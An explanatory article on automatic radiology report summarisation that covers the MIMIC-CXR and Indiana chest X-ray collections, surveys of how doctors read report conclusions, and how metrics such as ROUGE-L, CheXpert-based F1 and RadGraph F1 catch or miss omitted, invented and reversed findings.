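# Radiology report summarisation as a test of factual safety: the MIMIC-CXR and Indiana collections and the errors they expose

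## What is a radiology report, and what is a summarising system asked to do?

Radiology report summarisation is the automatic writing of a report's short conclusion from its longer description of a scan. A radiologist, a doctor who specialises in reading medical images, normally writes both parts. Since 2018 researchers have built language systems for this task, and most have used two public collections of chest X-ray reports, MIMIC-CXR and the Indiana University collection. The task also interests researchers who study factual errors. Zhang, Merck and colleagues (2019) gave three reasons in *Optimizing the Factual Correctness of a Summary*: clinical observations are less ambiguous than the contents of everyday text, radiology reports draw on a fairly limited set of them, and a wrong statement can lead to a medical error.

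### The parts of a report

Brady (2018), in *Radiology reporting*, describes a radiology report as a formal document with legal weight that commits the radiologist to an official interpretation of one examination. An early example is a handwritten letter about an abdominal X-ray that William J. Morton, a New York doctor, sent to a colleague in May 1896. It listed the visible bones and noted that there were no kidney stones. Brady finds its structure little different from that of prose reports today.

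Most reports now have three sections. The background section gives the reason for the exam, the technique and any earlier exam used for comparison. The findings section describes everything the radiologist observed, normal or abnormal. The impression, which many guidelines call the conclusion, states what matters in one or a few sentences. Professional bodies divide the material a little differently. The European Society of Radiology's *Good practice for radiological reporting* (2011) has five headings (clinical referral, technique, findings, conclusion, advice). The UK's Royal College of Radiologists follows the same order, with clinical details, technical detail, observations and conclusion.

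The American College of Radiology's *ACR Practice Parameter for Communication of Diagnostic Imaging Findings*, revised in 2025, allows only doctors, including those still in training, to write the interpretation. Nurses and the technologists who take the images may not write even a draft. In *Learning to Summarize Radiology Findings*, Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2018) explain that the radiologist usually dictates the detailed findings, then condenses them into the impression with the patient's condition in mind. They considered this second step slow, repetitive and prone to error, since a radiologist can forget to carry over a crucial finding, and proposed automating it.

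### How many doctors read only the impression?

Papers on automatic summarisation often justify the task by the importance of the impression. Zhang and colleagues wrote in 2018 that over 50% of referring physicians (the doctors who order a scan and act on the report) read only the impression, and cited surveys from 1988 and 2011. The claim is weaker than these citations suggest. For the older survey, Lafortune, Breton and Baudouin sent 200 doctors a questionnaire, mainly about what makes a report useful, and whatever share of them skipped the findings, the answer is nearly four decades old. The newer survey is evidence against the claim. *How do referring clinicians want radiologists to report?* (Bosmans, Peremans and colleagues, 2011) drew on a survey of clinicians in Belgium and the Netherlands from 2008 and 2009. One respondent had supposed that many clinicians read only the conclusion,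 but just 2.4% of the clinicians entirely agreed with that and 20.7% partially agreed.

The most recent large survey, *How do non-radiologist physicians read and use the radiology report?* (Kassab, Bailly and colleagues, 2026), had similar results. It collected answers from 1,253 doctors in France between July 2023 and February 2024. Of these, 17.4% read only the conclusion and 28.5% read the entire report. The largest group, 31.8%, decided from the conclusion whether to read the findings. Most of the rest looked only at the images or varied their habits with the situation.

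Smaller surveys give fairly similar results. Ignácio, Souza and colleagues (2018), in *Radiology report*, surveyed 70 doctors at a Brazilian university hospital and found that 55.7% read reports in full and 38.6% read the conclusion and skimmed the rest. *Clinicians' Behavior Toward Radiology Reports* (2020) found almost the same split, 56.1% and 37.4%. In South Africa, a table in the *Survey on the radiology report at Chris Hani Baragwanath Academic Hospital* (2024) shows that 19.9% of 146 clinicians agreed that they read only the closing comments.

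All of these are doctors' own accounts of their diligence, which they may overstate. The French survey also had a response rate of 7.4%, most of its respondents were under 35, and it asked about CT and MRI scans, whose reports are longer than chest X-ray reports. Still, "about a fifth" is a better estimate than "over half".

Doctors still rely heavily on the impression. In the French survey, 81% of doctors said they always read the conclusion, against 37.5% for the findings. The conclusion was copied word for word into the patient's record by 55.7% of all respondents and 88.9% of emergency physicians. About 7% of all respondents admitted to a medical error caused by reading a report carelessly. Doctors who use the conclusion to decide whether to read on may be the most exposed to a summarising system's errors, because if the impression leaves out an abnormality, they have no cue to look for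 it.

### The task

The system receives a source, usually the findings section, as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) *x* = (*x*₁, …, *x*ₙ). It generates an impression *y* = (*y*₁, …, *y*ₘ) and also determines its length *m*. Zhang and colleagues defined the goal in 2018 as finding the *y* that best summarises the "salient and clinically significant findings" in *x*.

No formula determines which findings those are, so developers use the radiologist's own choice. Each report in a collection already has an impression, which serves as the reference impression, *r*. Developers typically train a system on many pairs of *x* and *r*, adjusting it until it assigns a high probability to *r* given *x*. They then run it on reports kept out of training and compare each *y* with the matching *r*.

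An ankle X-ray from the 2018 paper shows why copying the most important sentence is not enough. The findings described normal bone, an intact joint and no fracture, and the radiologist concluded "normal left ankle radiographs." A sentence-copying program returned the statement that there was no joint effusion (fluid in the joint), which was true but useless as a conclusion. A neural system that could mix copied words with new ones wrote "normal right ankle," which had the form of a conclusion but gave the wrong side. The correct side appeared only in the background section. A version with a separate component for reading the background got the side right, although pasting the background in front of the findings lowered average scores for the systems of that time.

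Writing an impression therefore means selecting from the findings, and how much to select varies from report to report. *Guidance in Radiology Report Summarization* (Trienes, Youssef and colleagues, 2023) used a program that could see the reference impression and picked the findings sentences that best matched it. On MIMIC-CXR, it picked one sentence for 52% of reports and two or three for 46%. On the Indiana collection, it picked none for 15% of reports. The wording also changes. On average, 73.4% of the adjacent word pairs in a MIMIC-CXR impression do not appear in the findings, compared with 86.8% in the Indiana collection.

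Those percentages overstate how much reasoning impressions contain, since plain rewording also creates new word pairs. But some impressions do contain inference. The American College of Radiology asks for a specific diagnosis where possible, a list of candidate diagnoses where appropriate, and suggestions for follow-up. The European Society of Radiology says the conclusion should weigh the image features together with clinical information and laboratory results, and answer the original complaint. A system that receives only the findings section has no laboratory results and often no record of the complaint, so it has to produce a conclusion that the radiologist wrote with more information.

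Summarising a report is easy to confuse with generating one, where a system writes the text directly from the image. A system that generates reports can misread the scan or misdescribe what it detected, and its output alone may not reveal which happened. A summarising system never receives the image and treats the findings as true, so if the radiologist overlooked a fracture, a perfectly faithful impression will omit it too. The task tests whether a system preserves facts already in writing when it condenses them.

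The other task is to turn an impression into plain language for patients, who in the United States have gained wider access to their records under the 21st Century Cures Act. Paschali, Aali and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Adversarial Evaluation of Large Language Models for Patient-Friendly Radiology Report Summarization* by changing terms in CT and MRI impressions, for instance "mild" to "severe", and checking whether the patient's version changed accordingly. They counted a finding as preserved only if the patient's version kept its condition, location, severity and certainty. Systems made up some content, including follow-up advice, explanations and body locations that were not in the impression.

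### One report and three errors

An invented chest X-ray report, modelled loosely on an example that Zhang and colleagues used in 2019, makes the possible errors concrete.

> **Findings:** Small right apical pneumothorax. Small pleural effusions on both sides, unchanged. No pulmonary edema. Heart size normal.
>
> **Reference impression:** Small right apical pneumothorax. Unchanged small bilateral pleural effusions.

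A pneumothorax is air that has leaked into the space between the lung and the chest wall, where it can make the lung collapse, and "apical" means it is at the top of the lung. A pleural effusion is fluid in that same space, and "bilateral" means on both sides. Pulmonary edema is fluid in the lung tissue itself, often a sign of heart failure. "Unchanged" means the effusions looked the same on an earlier exam. In the impression, the radiologist kept the two abnormal findings and dropped the two normal ones. Three of the four word pairs in the impression's second sentence are new, but the sentence adds no facts.

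Suppose a system writes only "Unchanged small bilateral pleural effusions." This is an omission, because it leaves out the pneumothorax, which the American College of Radiology lists among the findings that may need immediate or urgent intervention. A doctor who relies on this impression would think the patient is stable and might send them home, or skip the repeat X-ray that would show the air pocket growing. The impression is not the only safeguard, since in a well-run hospital the radiologist would probably also phone the doctor about a pneumothorax.

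Suppose instead that the system reproduces the reference and adds "Pneumonia." Nothing in the findings supports a lung infection, so this is an invented finding, often called a hallucination. The doctor may prescribe antibiotics the patient does not need, or stop looking for the real cause of a fever.

The worst of the three may be "No pneumothorax. Unchanged small bilateral pleural effusions." This is a reversal, a statement that contradicts the source about a finding. Like the omission, it hides the pneumothorax, but it also gives false reassurance. Brady reports, from a 2011 survey, that half of referring clinicians thought the radiologist might not have looked at a feature that the report failed to mention. Leaving out the pneumothorax would therefore leave those clinicians some doubt, which an explicit "no" removes. A doctor who ordered the X-ray to check for a punctured lung after inserting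 a catheter would take that "no" as the answer.

### Two standards of judgement

A reader can look for these errors by comparing the generated impression with the source or with the reference, and the choice changes what counts as an error. Content that the reference lacks is an addition, but it may still be true.

| Generated impression | Compared with the findings | Compared with the reference |
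|---|---|---|
| Unchanged small bilateral pleural effusions. | Omission | Omission |
| Small right apical pneumothorax. Unchanged small bilateral pleural effusions. Pneumonia. | Invented finding | Addition |
| No pneumothorax. Unchanged small bilateral pleural effusions. | Reversal | Reversal |
| Small right apical pneumothorax. Unchanged small bilateral pleural effusions. No pulmonary edema. | No error | Addition |

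The pneumonia and the absence of edema fall into the same category when the output is judged against the reference, although the first could lead to needless treatment and the second is correct and harmless. An omission can also count as an error against the findings but not against the reference. If the radiologist had written only "Small right apical pneumothorax", a system that also left out the effusions would match the reference exactly, but a doctor who compared its output with the findings might still want the effusions mentioned.

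The reference can also contain things that the source does not. Trienes and colleagues found passages in MIMIC-CXR impressions with no basis anywhere in the report. When a summary is scored against such an impression, leaving the passage out counts as an omission, and a system that happens to guess it gets credit for inventing it. Even the ankle report has this problem. If the source is only the findings section, it supports neither the correct word "left" nor the wrong word "right".

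Researchers have used both standards. In 2019 Zhang and colleagues checked facts against the reference summary, which a program can do easily because every report comes with one. Trienes and colleagues had experts mark omissions and additions relative to the reference. Findings that appeared in both texts but with the wrong meaning went into separate categories, so a reversed finding counted as neither an omission nor an addition. Paschali and colleagues had no reference summaries for patients, so they compared the generated summaries with the source. Rates of "omissions" or "hallucinations" from these studies are therefore not directly comparable.

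## Why are the MIMIC-CXR and Indiana collections used?

Zhang and colleagues chose radiology reports partly because the facts in them are fairly clear-cut and limited in range. A program can therefore turn an impression into a list of answers (pneumothorax present, edema absent) and compare it with the list from the reference. A summarisation system also has to be correct to be usable. About 30% of their 2018 system's summaries contained factual errors or inconsistencies, so they considered it unusable in practice.

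The range of facts seems small. Staff at the US National Library of Medicine tagged the main findings in 3,955 chest X-ray reports from Indiana to add them to the library's image search engine, Open-i. Demner-Fushman, Shooshan and colleagues report in *Annotation of Chest Radiology Reports for Indexing and Retrieval* that this took only 177 standard terms: 62 diseases, 17 signs, 10 objects such as catheters, 47 body parts and 41 attributes such as size and severity. The terms can combine into many more facts, since the most detailed tags joined one finding to seven qualifiers.

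The claim that reports are unambiguous is weaker, because radiologists hedge. The annotators counted a finding as present if the report called it "probably" there or described the image as "consistent with" it, but they left most other hedged findings untagged. One impression mentioned a blunted corner at the base of the left lung, which could mean either a lingering pleural effusion or scarring. The annotators tagged only the blunting. If a system shortened this to "left pleural effusion", a yes-or-no list of findings could not show that the uncertainty had been lost. The CheXpert labeller, which many researchers use to read chest X-ray reports, has a third label, "uncertain", for such cases.

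A program also has to handle negations such as "no". The library's standard indexing software, which did not, assigned 11,923 terms to the Indiana reports, and the annotators judged 8,478 of them wrong or partly wrong. A second program that did handle negation got 1,766 of 6,620 terms wrong.

Zhang and colleagues tested their ideas on private reports, 130,850 from Stanford University Hospital and 139,654 from Rhode Island Hospital, so other researchers could not repeat the experiment or test a rival system on the same reports. *Toward Expanding the Scope of Radiology Report Summarization* (Chen, Varma and colleagues, 2022) described this as a problem with many studies in the field.

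The choice of hospital can affect a score more than the choice of method. Zhang and colleagues trained the same baseline system on each hospital's reports and measured its factual F1, the agreement between the observations in the generated and reference impressions. The system scored 55.9 at Stanford and 69.3 in Rhode Island. That gap of 13.4 points is larger than the gain from their new training method at either hospital. A team that scored 65 at a third hospital could not have known whether its system was better than theirs. Public collections make such comparisons possible because everyone can test on the same reports.

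### MIMIC-CXR

Several large sets of chest X-rays were already public in 2019, but most were of little use for summarisation because their labels, such as "pneumonia: yes", could not teach a system how radiologists write conclusions. *MIMIC-CXR, a de-identified publicly available database* (Johnson, Pollard and colleagues, 2019) lists two such sets, 112,120 images from the US National Institutes of Health and 224,316 from Stanford, each with 14 labels.

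MIMIC-CXR includes the reports themselves. It covers 227,835 exams of 65,379 patients at one Boston hospital, Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, between 2011 and 2016. Johnson and colleagues identified everyone who had a chest X-ray in the emergency department, then collected all of those patients' chest X-rays from the same period, including those taken elsewhere in the hospital.

This way of selecting patients leaves out anyone who only had routine outpatient X-rays, while people who fell ill repeatedly appear many times. The average is about 3.5 exams per patient. A third of the images come from portable machines, which staff bring to patients who are often too ill to go to the X-ray room. Many reports therefore describe how a known problem has changed over several days or whether a tube is in the right position, and their impressions depend on comparison with an earlier image.

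Before releasing the reports, the team ran a program that replaced identifying details with three underscores. It removed more than US privacy law requires, including years, clinicians' names and the names of states and countries. To check the program, the team marked the identifying words in 2,238 reports by hand. It had missed 8 of the 9,778 they marked: four clinicians' names, two sets of clinicians' initials and two mistyped dates. The team deleted these eight, but at the same rate about 800 would remain in the whole collection. Although none of the eight was a patient's name, this is a good reason to control who can read the reports.

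The blanks remove little medical content, but they hide the dates of earlier exams, so the text alone doesn't show whether an effusion has been "unchanged" for a day or a year. The image files keep the intervals because the team shifted all of a patient's dates by the same amount. The team also removed a block of clinical information that the hospital's record system had added to each report, so a summarising system has only the history that the radiologist dictated.

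Access to MIMIC-CXR is free, but users must apply through PhysioNet, an online repository for medical research data, and complete a course on research with human subjects. They also sign an agreement not to share the data or try to identify patients, and to release the code behind any publication, which makes results easier to repeat.

### The Indiana collection

The Indiana collection is older and far smaller than MIMIC-CXR, and anyone can search and download it through the National Library of Medicine's Open-i. It has 3,996 reports and 8,121 images. Rajaraman, Folio and colleagues (2021) report in *Improved Semantic Segmentation of Tuberculosis—Consistent Findings in Chest X-rays* that these come from several hospitals affiliated with the Indiana University School of Medicine.

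In the Indiana collection, 41% of the reports are normal. Demner-Fushman and colleagues had a clinician and a medical librarian sort the 3,955 reports before tagging them, and the two marked 2,314 as abnormal. A system that wrote "normal chest" for every patient would therefore be right about two times in five. Normal reports also lower the measured rate of dangerous omissions, because they have no abnormal finding to leave out.

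Trienes and colleagues scored generated impressions with ROUGE-1, which measures how many words an impression shares with the reference. A system that copied sentences from the findings scored lower on the Indiana collection than on MIMIC-CXR (23.6 against 32.7), as expected, because Indiana impressions contain more wording that isn't in the findings. But a system that composed its own sentences scored much higher on the Indiana collection (60.1 against 46.3). This is probably because Indiana impressions repeat a few standard phrases for normal exams, which a system can learn to write without capturing much of the findings.

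The Indiana team was stricter than the Boston team about removing identifying details. Its program replaced anything suspicious with "XXXX", and a manual check found no identifiers left in the text. But the program also deleted ordinary medical words. One report on PubAnnotation, a site for annotated texts, contains the sentence "XXXX sternotomy XXXX are in XXXX and intact", which is presumably about the wires that hold the breastbone together after heart surgery. A reader can fill that gap, but others are harder. Demner-Fushman and colleagues tagged nothing in a sentence about the alignment of the shoulder blade and spine because they could not tell whether the missing words belonged to a finding. If a system guesses such a word, the guess cannot be checked against the source.

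The same report shows how much a radiologist may leave out of the impression. The findings section lists the sternotomy and mild wear in the spine, and notes that the frontal image cut off the lower corners of the chest, where small effusions tend to collect. The impression reads only "No acute radiographic cardiopulmonary process." If a generated impression mentioned the cut-off corners, this would count as an addition to the reference, but a doctor might find it useful.

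### From reports to usable pairs

Neither collection comes with findings and impressions already paired, so developers have to extract the pairs themselves. Trienes and colleagues kept a report only if it had exactly one findings section of at least ten tokens and exactly one impression of at least two tokens. They discarded the background section.

| | MIMIC-CXR | Indiana collection |
|---|---|---|
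| Reports in the collection | 227,835 | 3,996 |
| Usable pairs | 125,061 | 3,346 |
| Training pairs | 122,500 | 2,342 |
| Validation pairs (for choosing settings) | 963 | 334 |
| Test pairs | 1,598 | 670 |
| Average length of findings | 56 tokens | 37 tokens |
| Average length of impression | 15 tokens | 8 tokens |

They kept 84% of the Indiana reports but only 55% of those in MIMIC-CXR. Most of the loss in MIMIC-CXR seems to come from missing sections. Chen and colleagues required only that a report have both a findings section and an impression, and they still kept 128,003 reports. Some of these sections may be present but under an unusual heading. When Chen and colleagues extracted CT and MRI reports from MIMIC-III, an older database from the same hospital, they found 537 possible headings for the findings.

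Studies that use the same collection may draw on slightly different sets of reports. Chen and colleagues counted 3,268 usable reports in the Indiana collection, 78 fewer than Trienes and colleagues. MIMIC-CXR has an official division into training, validation and test reports, but Trienes and colleagues divided the Indiana reports at random, and a team that makes its own random division will test on different patients.

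The test sets are also small for studying rare errors. Suppose a system reverses a serious finding in one report out of 200. One would expect about eight cases in the MIMIC-CXR test set and three in the Indiana test set. If experts read all 670 Indiana outputs and found no such error, the true rate could still be as high as 0.45%. (When a test finds no errors, the upper limit with 95% confidence is roughly three divided by the number of reports.)

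### Training at one hospital and testing at another

MIMIC-CXR is the obvious choice for training because it is large, although some of its reports have identical findings sections but different impressions. The Indiana collection is small for training. Trienes and colleagues normally kept the version of each system with the lowest error on the validation reports, but on the Indiana collection this error was so unstable that they chose by ROUGE score instead.

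The Indiana reports are more valuable as a test of transfer. A system trained only on Boston reports may learn that hospital's usual phrasing and its habits about what to mention. Testing it on Indiana reports shows whether it still works when those habits differ. Zhang and colleagues had a similar aim when they split their private reports by date instead of at random, so that they could test systems on reports from a different period.

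Training a separate system on each collection can show whether a method works on more than one kind of report, though it does not test transfer. Trienes and colleagues did this with a method that gives the system pre-selected sentences from the findings as hints about what to include. With a suitable number of hints for each report, it beat a system without hints on MIMIC-CXR but not on the Indiana collection, a difference that testing on MIMIC-CXR alone would not have shown.

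A system trained on MIMIC-CXR, whose reports come from Boston, does not necessarily make more factual errors on the Indiana collection if it scores lower there. The Boston impressions are almost twice as long on average, and comparison with the reference impression penalises a correct conclusion written in a different style. Someone has to check the output against the findings to tell whether it omitted a pneumothorax or only differed in style.

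### Could a model have seen the test reports?

Language models are trained on huge amounts of text, much of it from the web. If that text included a report from the test set, the model might reproduce the radiologist's impression from memory, and its score would be a poor measure of how well it would summarise a new patient's report.

The Indiana reports are especially exposed to this problem. They have been openly available for over a decade, and copies have spread. Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, hosts one marked as open access under a Creative Commons licence. This does not prove that any particular model has memorised the reports, but a high score on the Indiana collection is weak evidence of skill when the model's developer does not disclose the training data.

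Access controls make a web crawler less likely to pick up MIMIC-CXR by accident, but researchers can still train models on MIMIC data deliberately. Chen and colleagues left several medical language models, including ClinicalBERT and Clinical-T5, out of their comparison because the developers had trained them on text from MIMIC-III, which included reports in the test set. PhysioNet's *Guidelines for creating datasets and models from MIMIC* (2024) tell researchers to treat any model derived from MIMIC as sensitive and to share it only through PhysioNet, under the same agreement as the original data.

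PhysioNet's rules also make it harder to test commercial models, which usually run on a company's servers. Under PhysioNet's licence, users may not share access to the data with anyone. PhysioNet's *Responsible use of MIMIC data with online services like GPT* (2023) applied this rule to ChatGPT and OpenAI's API. It suggested Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service as an alternative, as long as researchers opted out of human review of the data.

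The newer notice, PhysioNet's *Use of MIMIC Data with Large Language Models and Online Services* (2025), endorses no company. It repeats that users may not send the data to third parties through programming interfaces or online platforms, and strongly recommends models that run on researchers' own machines. But researchers who use a cloud service must verify that it keeps no data, does not train on it and allows no human review. PhysioNet warns that even services that promise "zero data retention" may log or cache text, and tells researchers to avoid any service whose practices they cannot fully verify. These rules seem to allow a cloud service only in the rare case where a researcher can check how it handles data.

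Researchers can easily test a commercial model on the Indiana reports, but the model may already have been trained on them. It is less likely to have been trained on the MIMIC-CXR reports, but these are much harder to use without breaking the rules. New reports from a researcher's own hospital would avoid the training problem, but if the hospital cannot publish them, nobody else can check the result.

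Access now depends on location too. PhysioNet's *2025 News* (2025) announced in July that users in China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela could no longer open certain controlled-access datasets because of a US Justice Department rule on transfers of sensitive personal data. The announcement does not name the datasets. If MIMIC-CXR is among them, the rule shuts out researchers who have helped to build this field. For example, two of the five people who wrote Chen and colleagues' paper worked at institutions in Shenzhen.

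### What both collections leave out

Both collections contain only chest X-ray reports, which are unusually short. Chen and colleagues built a larger collection, MIMIC-RRS, to cover other scans. It combines the MIMIC-CXR reports with 79,779 CT and MRI reports from MIMIC-III. The findings sections averaged 49 words for chest X-rays and 205 for MRI scans of the abdomen.

Longer reports can be much harder to summarise. Chen and colleagues trained and tested BART-large, an older language model, separately on each type of scan. They measured RadGraph F1, which compares the clinical terms in the generated and reference impressions. The model scored 43.0 on chest X-rays but only 15.9 on CT scans of the abdomen and pelvis. Having far more chest X-rays to learn from cannot fully explain the gap, because the model scored 38.3 on CT scans of the spine with about a third as many reports as for the abdomen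 and pelvis. A low error rate on chest X-rays is therefore poor evidence about other scans.

MIMIC-RRS is still in English and from the same Boston hospital. Chen and colleagues list 206,222 Spanish reports in PadChest, a collection of chest X-rays from a hospital in Alicante. A system that handles "no pneumothorax" and "cannot exclude pneumonia" correctly in English may not handle the equivalent phrases correctly in another language.

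Both collections also come from the United States, which has many radiologists. Johnson and colleagues hoped that automated analysis of X-rays would help places with very few, such as Rwanda, which had 11 radiologists for 12 million people in 2015. Diseases like tuberculosis are much more common there than in Boston or Indiana, so a summarising system trained on these collections would have had few examples of them to learn from. The reports also predate COVID-19, so testing a system only on them doesn't show how well it summarises reports of a disease that is new to radiologists.

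## How are omitted and invented findings measured?

Most automatic scores compare a generated impression with the reference impression and ignore the findings section, so they cannot show whether an addition is invented. The oldest scores compare words, later ones compare medical facts, and the newest use a language model to list the errors.

### Shared words

ROUGE-1 counts the single words that two texts share, and ROUGE-2 counts adjacent word pairs. ROUGE-L uses the longest common subsequence (LCS), which is the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. Dividing the length of this series by the length of the generated impression *y* gives precision, and dividing it by the length of the reference *r* gives recall. The usual version of ROUGE-L balances the two:

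ROUGE-L = 2 × LCS(*y*, *r*) / (|*y*| + |*r*|)

Here |*y*| and |*r*| are the numbers of words. Papers often multiply the result by 100.

The invented report from the first section has a nine-word reference: "Small right apical pneumothorax. Unchanged small bilateral pleural effusions." The reversed version, "No pneumothorax. Unchanged small bilateral pleural effusions", has seven words. Six of them appear in the reference in the same order, so it scores 12/16, or 0.75. A correct impression in different words might read "There is a small pneumothorax at the right apex. Effusions on both sides have not changed." It has 16 words, but its longest common series with the reference is only "small … pneumothorax … effusions", so it scores 6/25, or 0.24. The reversed impression scores about three times as high as the correct one, even though it could lead a doctor to send a patient home with a collapsing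 lung.

BERTScore is meant to reduce this problem by comparing numerical representations of words from a neural network, so that different words with similar meanings can match. Zhang and colleagues found that it and similar scores worked poorly on radiology reports because their networks had learned mostly from web pages and news.

### Labels for 14 observations

A program that compares facts first has to extract them. The CheXpert labeller analyses the grammar of each sentence and applies rules to decide whether an observation is present, absent or uncertain. CheXbert assigns the same labels with a neural network. The 14 labels are:

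- **Heart and centre of the chest:** cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart) and enlarged cardiomediastinum (a widened outline of the heart and the structures around it)
- **Lungs:** lung opacity, lung lesion, edema, consolidation (air spaces filled with fluid or other material), pneumonia and atelectasis (partly collapsed lung tissue)
- **Space around the lungs:** pneumothorax, pleural effusion and other pleural abnormalities
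- **Other:** fracture, support devices (such as tubes and pacemakers) and "no finding"

Zhang and colleagues defined the factual accuracy of a summary as the share of observations on which it agrees with the reference. If *v*ᵢ is the label of observation *i* in the reference, *v̂*ᵢ is its label in the generated impression and *m* is the number of observations, then:

*s* = (number of observations for which *v̂*ᵢ = *v*ᵢ) / *m*

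The table shows the scores from this formula and from ROUGE-L for six versions of the invented impression. The calculation assumes that the labeller makes no mistakes and that "absent" and "not mentioned" count as the same answer.

| Generated impression | What is wrong | ROUGE-L | Matching labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged small bilateral pleural effusions. | Pneumothorax omitted | 0.71 | 13/14 |
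| No pneumothorax. Unchanged small bilateral pleural effusions. | Pneumothorax reversed | 0.75 | 13/14 |
| Small right apical pneumothorax. Unchanged small bilateral pleural effusions. Pneumonia. | Pneumonia invented | 0.95 | 13/14 |
| Small left apical pneumothorax. Unchanged small bilateral pleural effusions. | Wrong side | 0.89 | 14/14 |
| Small right apical pneumothorax. Unchanged small bilateral pleural effusions. No pulmonary edema. | Nothing | 0.86 | 14/14 |
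| There is a small pneumothorax at the right apex. Effusions on both sides have not changed. | Nothing | 0.24 | 14/14 |

The labels correct the worst faults of ROUGE-L. Rewording no longer lowers the score, and neither does the true statement about edema, which ROUGE-L penalised more than the invented pneumonia only because it is two words longer. But omitting, reversing and inventing an observation all give a score of 13/14, although the reversal is probably the most dangerous. The labels also do not record side, size or change over time, so naming the wrong side does not lower the score.

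Errors in findings outside the list do not lower the score. For example, the list does not include free air under the diaphragm, which often means that the stomach or bowel has burst, a surgical emergency. If the radiologist reported it and the system left it out, the labels would not show the omission.

### Why F1 replaces accuracy

Accuracy is also misleading for rare findings. If 20 of 1,000 reports describe a pneumothorax and a system never mentions one, its accuracy on this observation is still 98%, because it is right about the other 980 reports.

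F1 ignores the reports in which both texts lack the observation. It uses only the true positives (TP), where both impressions have it, the false positives (FP), where only the generated one does, and the false negatives (FN), where only the reference does:

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

The system has no true positives and 20 false negatives, so its F1 is 0. Zhang and colleagues computed F1 for each observation over the whole test set, averaged the scores, and called the result factual F1.

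F1 combines omissions and additions into one number, so it cannot show which error a system makes more often. A system that reports 10 of 20 pneumothoraxes and adds none has an F1 of 0.67, as does one that reports all 20 and adds 20 false ones. Readers need separate precision and recall figures to tell whether a system tends to miss disease or raise false alarms.

Zhang and colleagues found that F1 for rare observations varied greatly when they retrained the same system from a different random start, so they dropped every observation present in fewer than 3% of validation reports. Under that rule, the pneumothorax in the example above would not count. They also dropped "other pleural abnormalities" and "support devices" as ambiguous. This left nine observations for Stanford and eight for Rhode Island, and neither list includes fractures or lung lesions. A system could therefore omit a possible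 tumour or a misplaced breathing tube without lowering its score.

According to the review *Recent advances in artificial intelligence for radiology report generation*, some studies average over all 14 observations, while others use only five (atelectasis, cardiomegaly, consolidation, edema and pleural effusion), which leaves out pneumothorax. Some studies calculate F1 for each observation and average the results, so rare and common observations count equally. Others pool all the cases before calculating F1, which gives common observations more weight.

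Studies also differ in how they count hedged statements. Zhang and colleagues counted "uncertain" as present, whereas *A Clinical Evaluation of Conformal Prediction for Chest Radiograph Report Generation* (2026) counted it as not positive. If a system shortens "possible pneumonia" to "pneumonia", the two match under the first rule, but the change counts as an addition under the second. The 2026 study also gave a perfect score to 12 pairs of reports in which neither text had a positive label. If another study scored such pairs as zero or left them out, the same outputs would get a different average.

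The labellers also make mistakes. Zhang and colleagues cite an F1 above 95% for CheXpert against radiologists' annotations, but they found it less accurate on findings sections, which differ in style from the impressions it was built for. *A DeepSeek-powered AI system for automated chest radiograph interpretation in clinical practice* built another labeller from a language model because CheXbert's performance varied on its data.

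### High overlap with fewer correct facts

Trienes and colleagues tested BertAbs, a neural system that writes its own sentences, on both collections. Its ROUGE-1 score was 62.0 on the Indiana collection and 48.4 on MIMIC-CXR. Its factual F1 was 39.3 on the Indiana collection and 47.3 on MIMIC-CXR. Its summaries therefore shared more words with the radiologists' summaries on the Indiana collection than on MIMIC-CXR, but agreed with them less on the facts.

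Differences between the collections could explain some of this, but the two scores also diverge within the Indiana collection. There, the system that only copied sentences from the findings scored 38 points below BertAbs on ROUGE-1 (23.6) but slightly above it on factual F1 (42.8). This small lead may not be real, since the labeller is less reliable on sentences in the style of the findings, but BertAbs still showed no factual advantage despite its much higher word overlap.

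One likely reason is that Indiana's many normal reports contain stock phrases. Matching these phrases raises ROUGE, but factual F1 depends mostly on the abnormal reports. At Stanford, the baseline system of Zhang and colleagues also overused a stock phrase, writing "no significant interval change" in 34% of its outputs, while radiologists used it in 17% of theirs.

The small size of the Indiana collection may matter too. It may have enough training reports for a model to learn stock phrases but not uncommon diseases. An observation that occurs in 1% of reports appears only about seven times in the test set, so a couple of mistakes can change its F1 a lot. Separate scores for normal and abnormal reports would help test the first explanation.

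### Entities and relations

RadGraph F1 covers more than 14 observations and accounts for location and severity. Chen and colleagues used it for CT and MRI impressions, where chest X-ray labels are unsuitable. RadGraph itself is a set of reports in which radiologists marked 14,579 entities and 10,889 relations. A neural network trained on these annotations can mark new reports the same way.

An entity is a word or phrase that names a body part or an observation, and each observation is labelled present, absent or uncertain. A relation connects two entities. "Small right apical pneumothorax", for example, contains four entities and three relations. "Pneumothorax" is an observation that is present, and "apical" is a location. "Small" modifies "pneumothorax", "right" modifies "apical", and "pneumothorax" is located at "apical".

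As the review *Vision-language models for medical report generation and visual question answering* explains, two entities match if they have the same text and the same type. Two relations match if they have the same type and connect the same entities. The program calculates one F1 for entities and another for relations, then averages them. Marking the graphs by hand for three versions of the phrase gives these scores:

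| Generated text | Matching entities | Matching relations | RadGraph F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pneumothorax. | 0 of 4 | 0 of 3 | 0 |
| Small left apical pneumothorax. | 3 of 4 | 2 of 3 | 0.71 |
| There is a small pneumothorax at the right apex. | 3 of 4 | 1 of 3 | 0.54 |

Under RadGraph F1, the reversal scores zero because "pneumothorax" has a different status. Naming the wrong side also lowers the score, which it did not do with the labels. But the correct rewording scores lower than the version with the wrong side, because "apex" and "apical" are different words and two relations depend on them. RadGraph F1 therefore still partly measures whether a system uses the radiologist's vocabulary.

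Papers use the same name for different versions of this measure. *A Review of Longitudinal Radiology Report Generation* (2025) describes another version that compares the entities together with their relations. Chen and colleagues had only limited evidence that their version works on other scans. One radiologist judged the extracted entities correct, and they acknowledge that this was not a systematic test.

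The extraction is also imperfect. *Bridging semantics and clinical fidelity* puts the network's F1 at roughly 0.73 to 0.82 on reports it had not been trained on, and infers that even a perfectly faithful report would score well below 1. This holds only if the wording differs, because the network makes the same mistakes in two identical texts and the score is then 1.

### Scores built to match radiologists

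To find out which scores agree with radiologists, Yu, Endo and colleagues (2023) needed radiologists' own error counts. Ostmeier, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *GREEN*, describe the resulting dataset, ReXVal. It has 50 MIMIC-CXR cases with four candidate reports each, and six radiologists counted six types of error in every candidate:

- a false finding
- a missing finding
- a finding in the wrong place
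- a finding with the wrong severity
- a comparison with an earlier exam that the reference does not make
- a missing comparison that describes a change since an earlier exam

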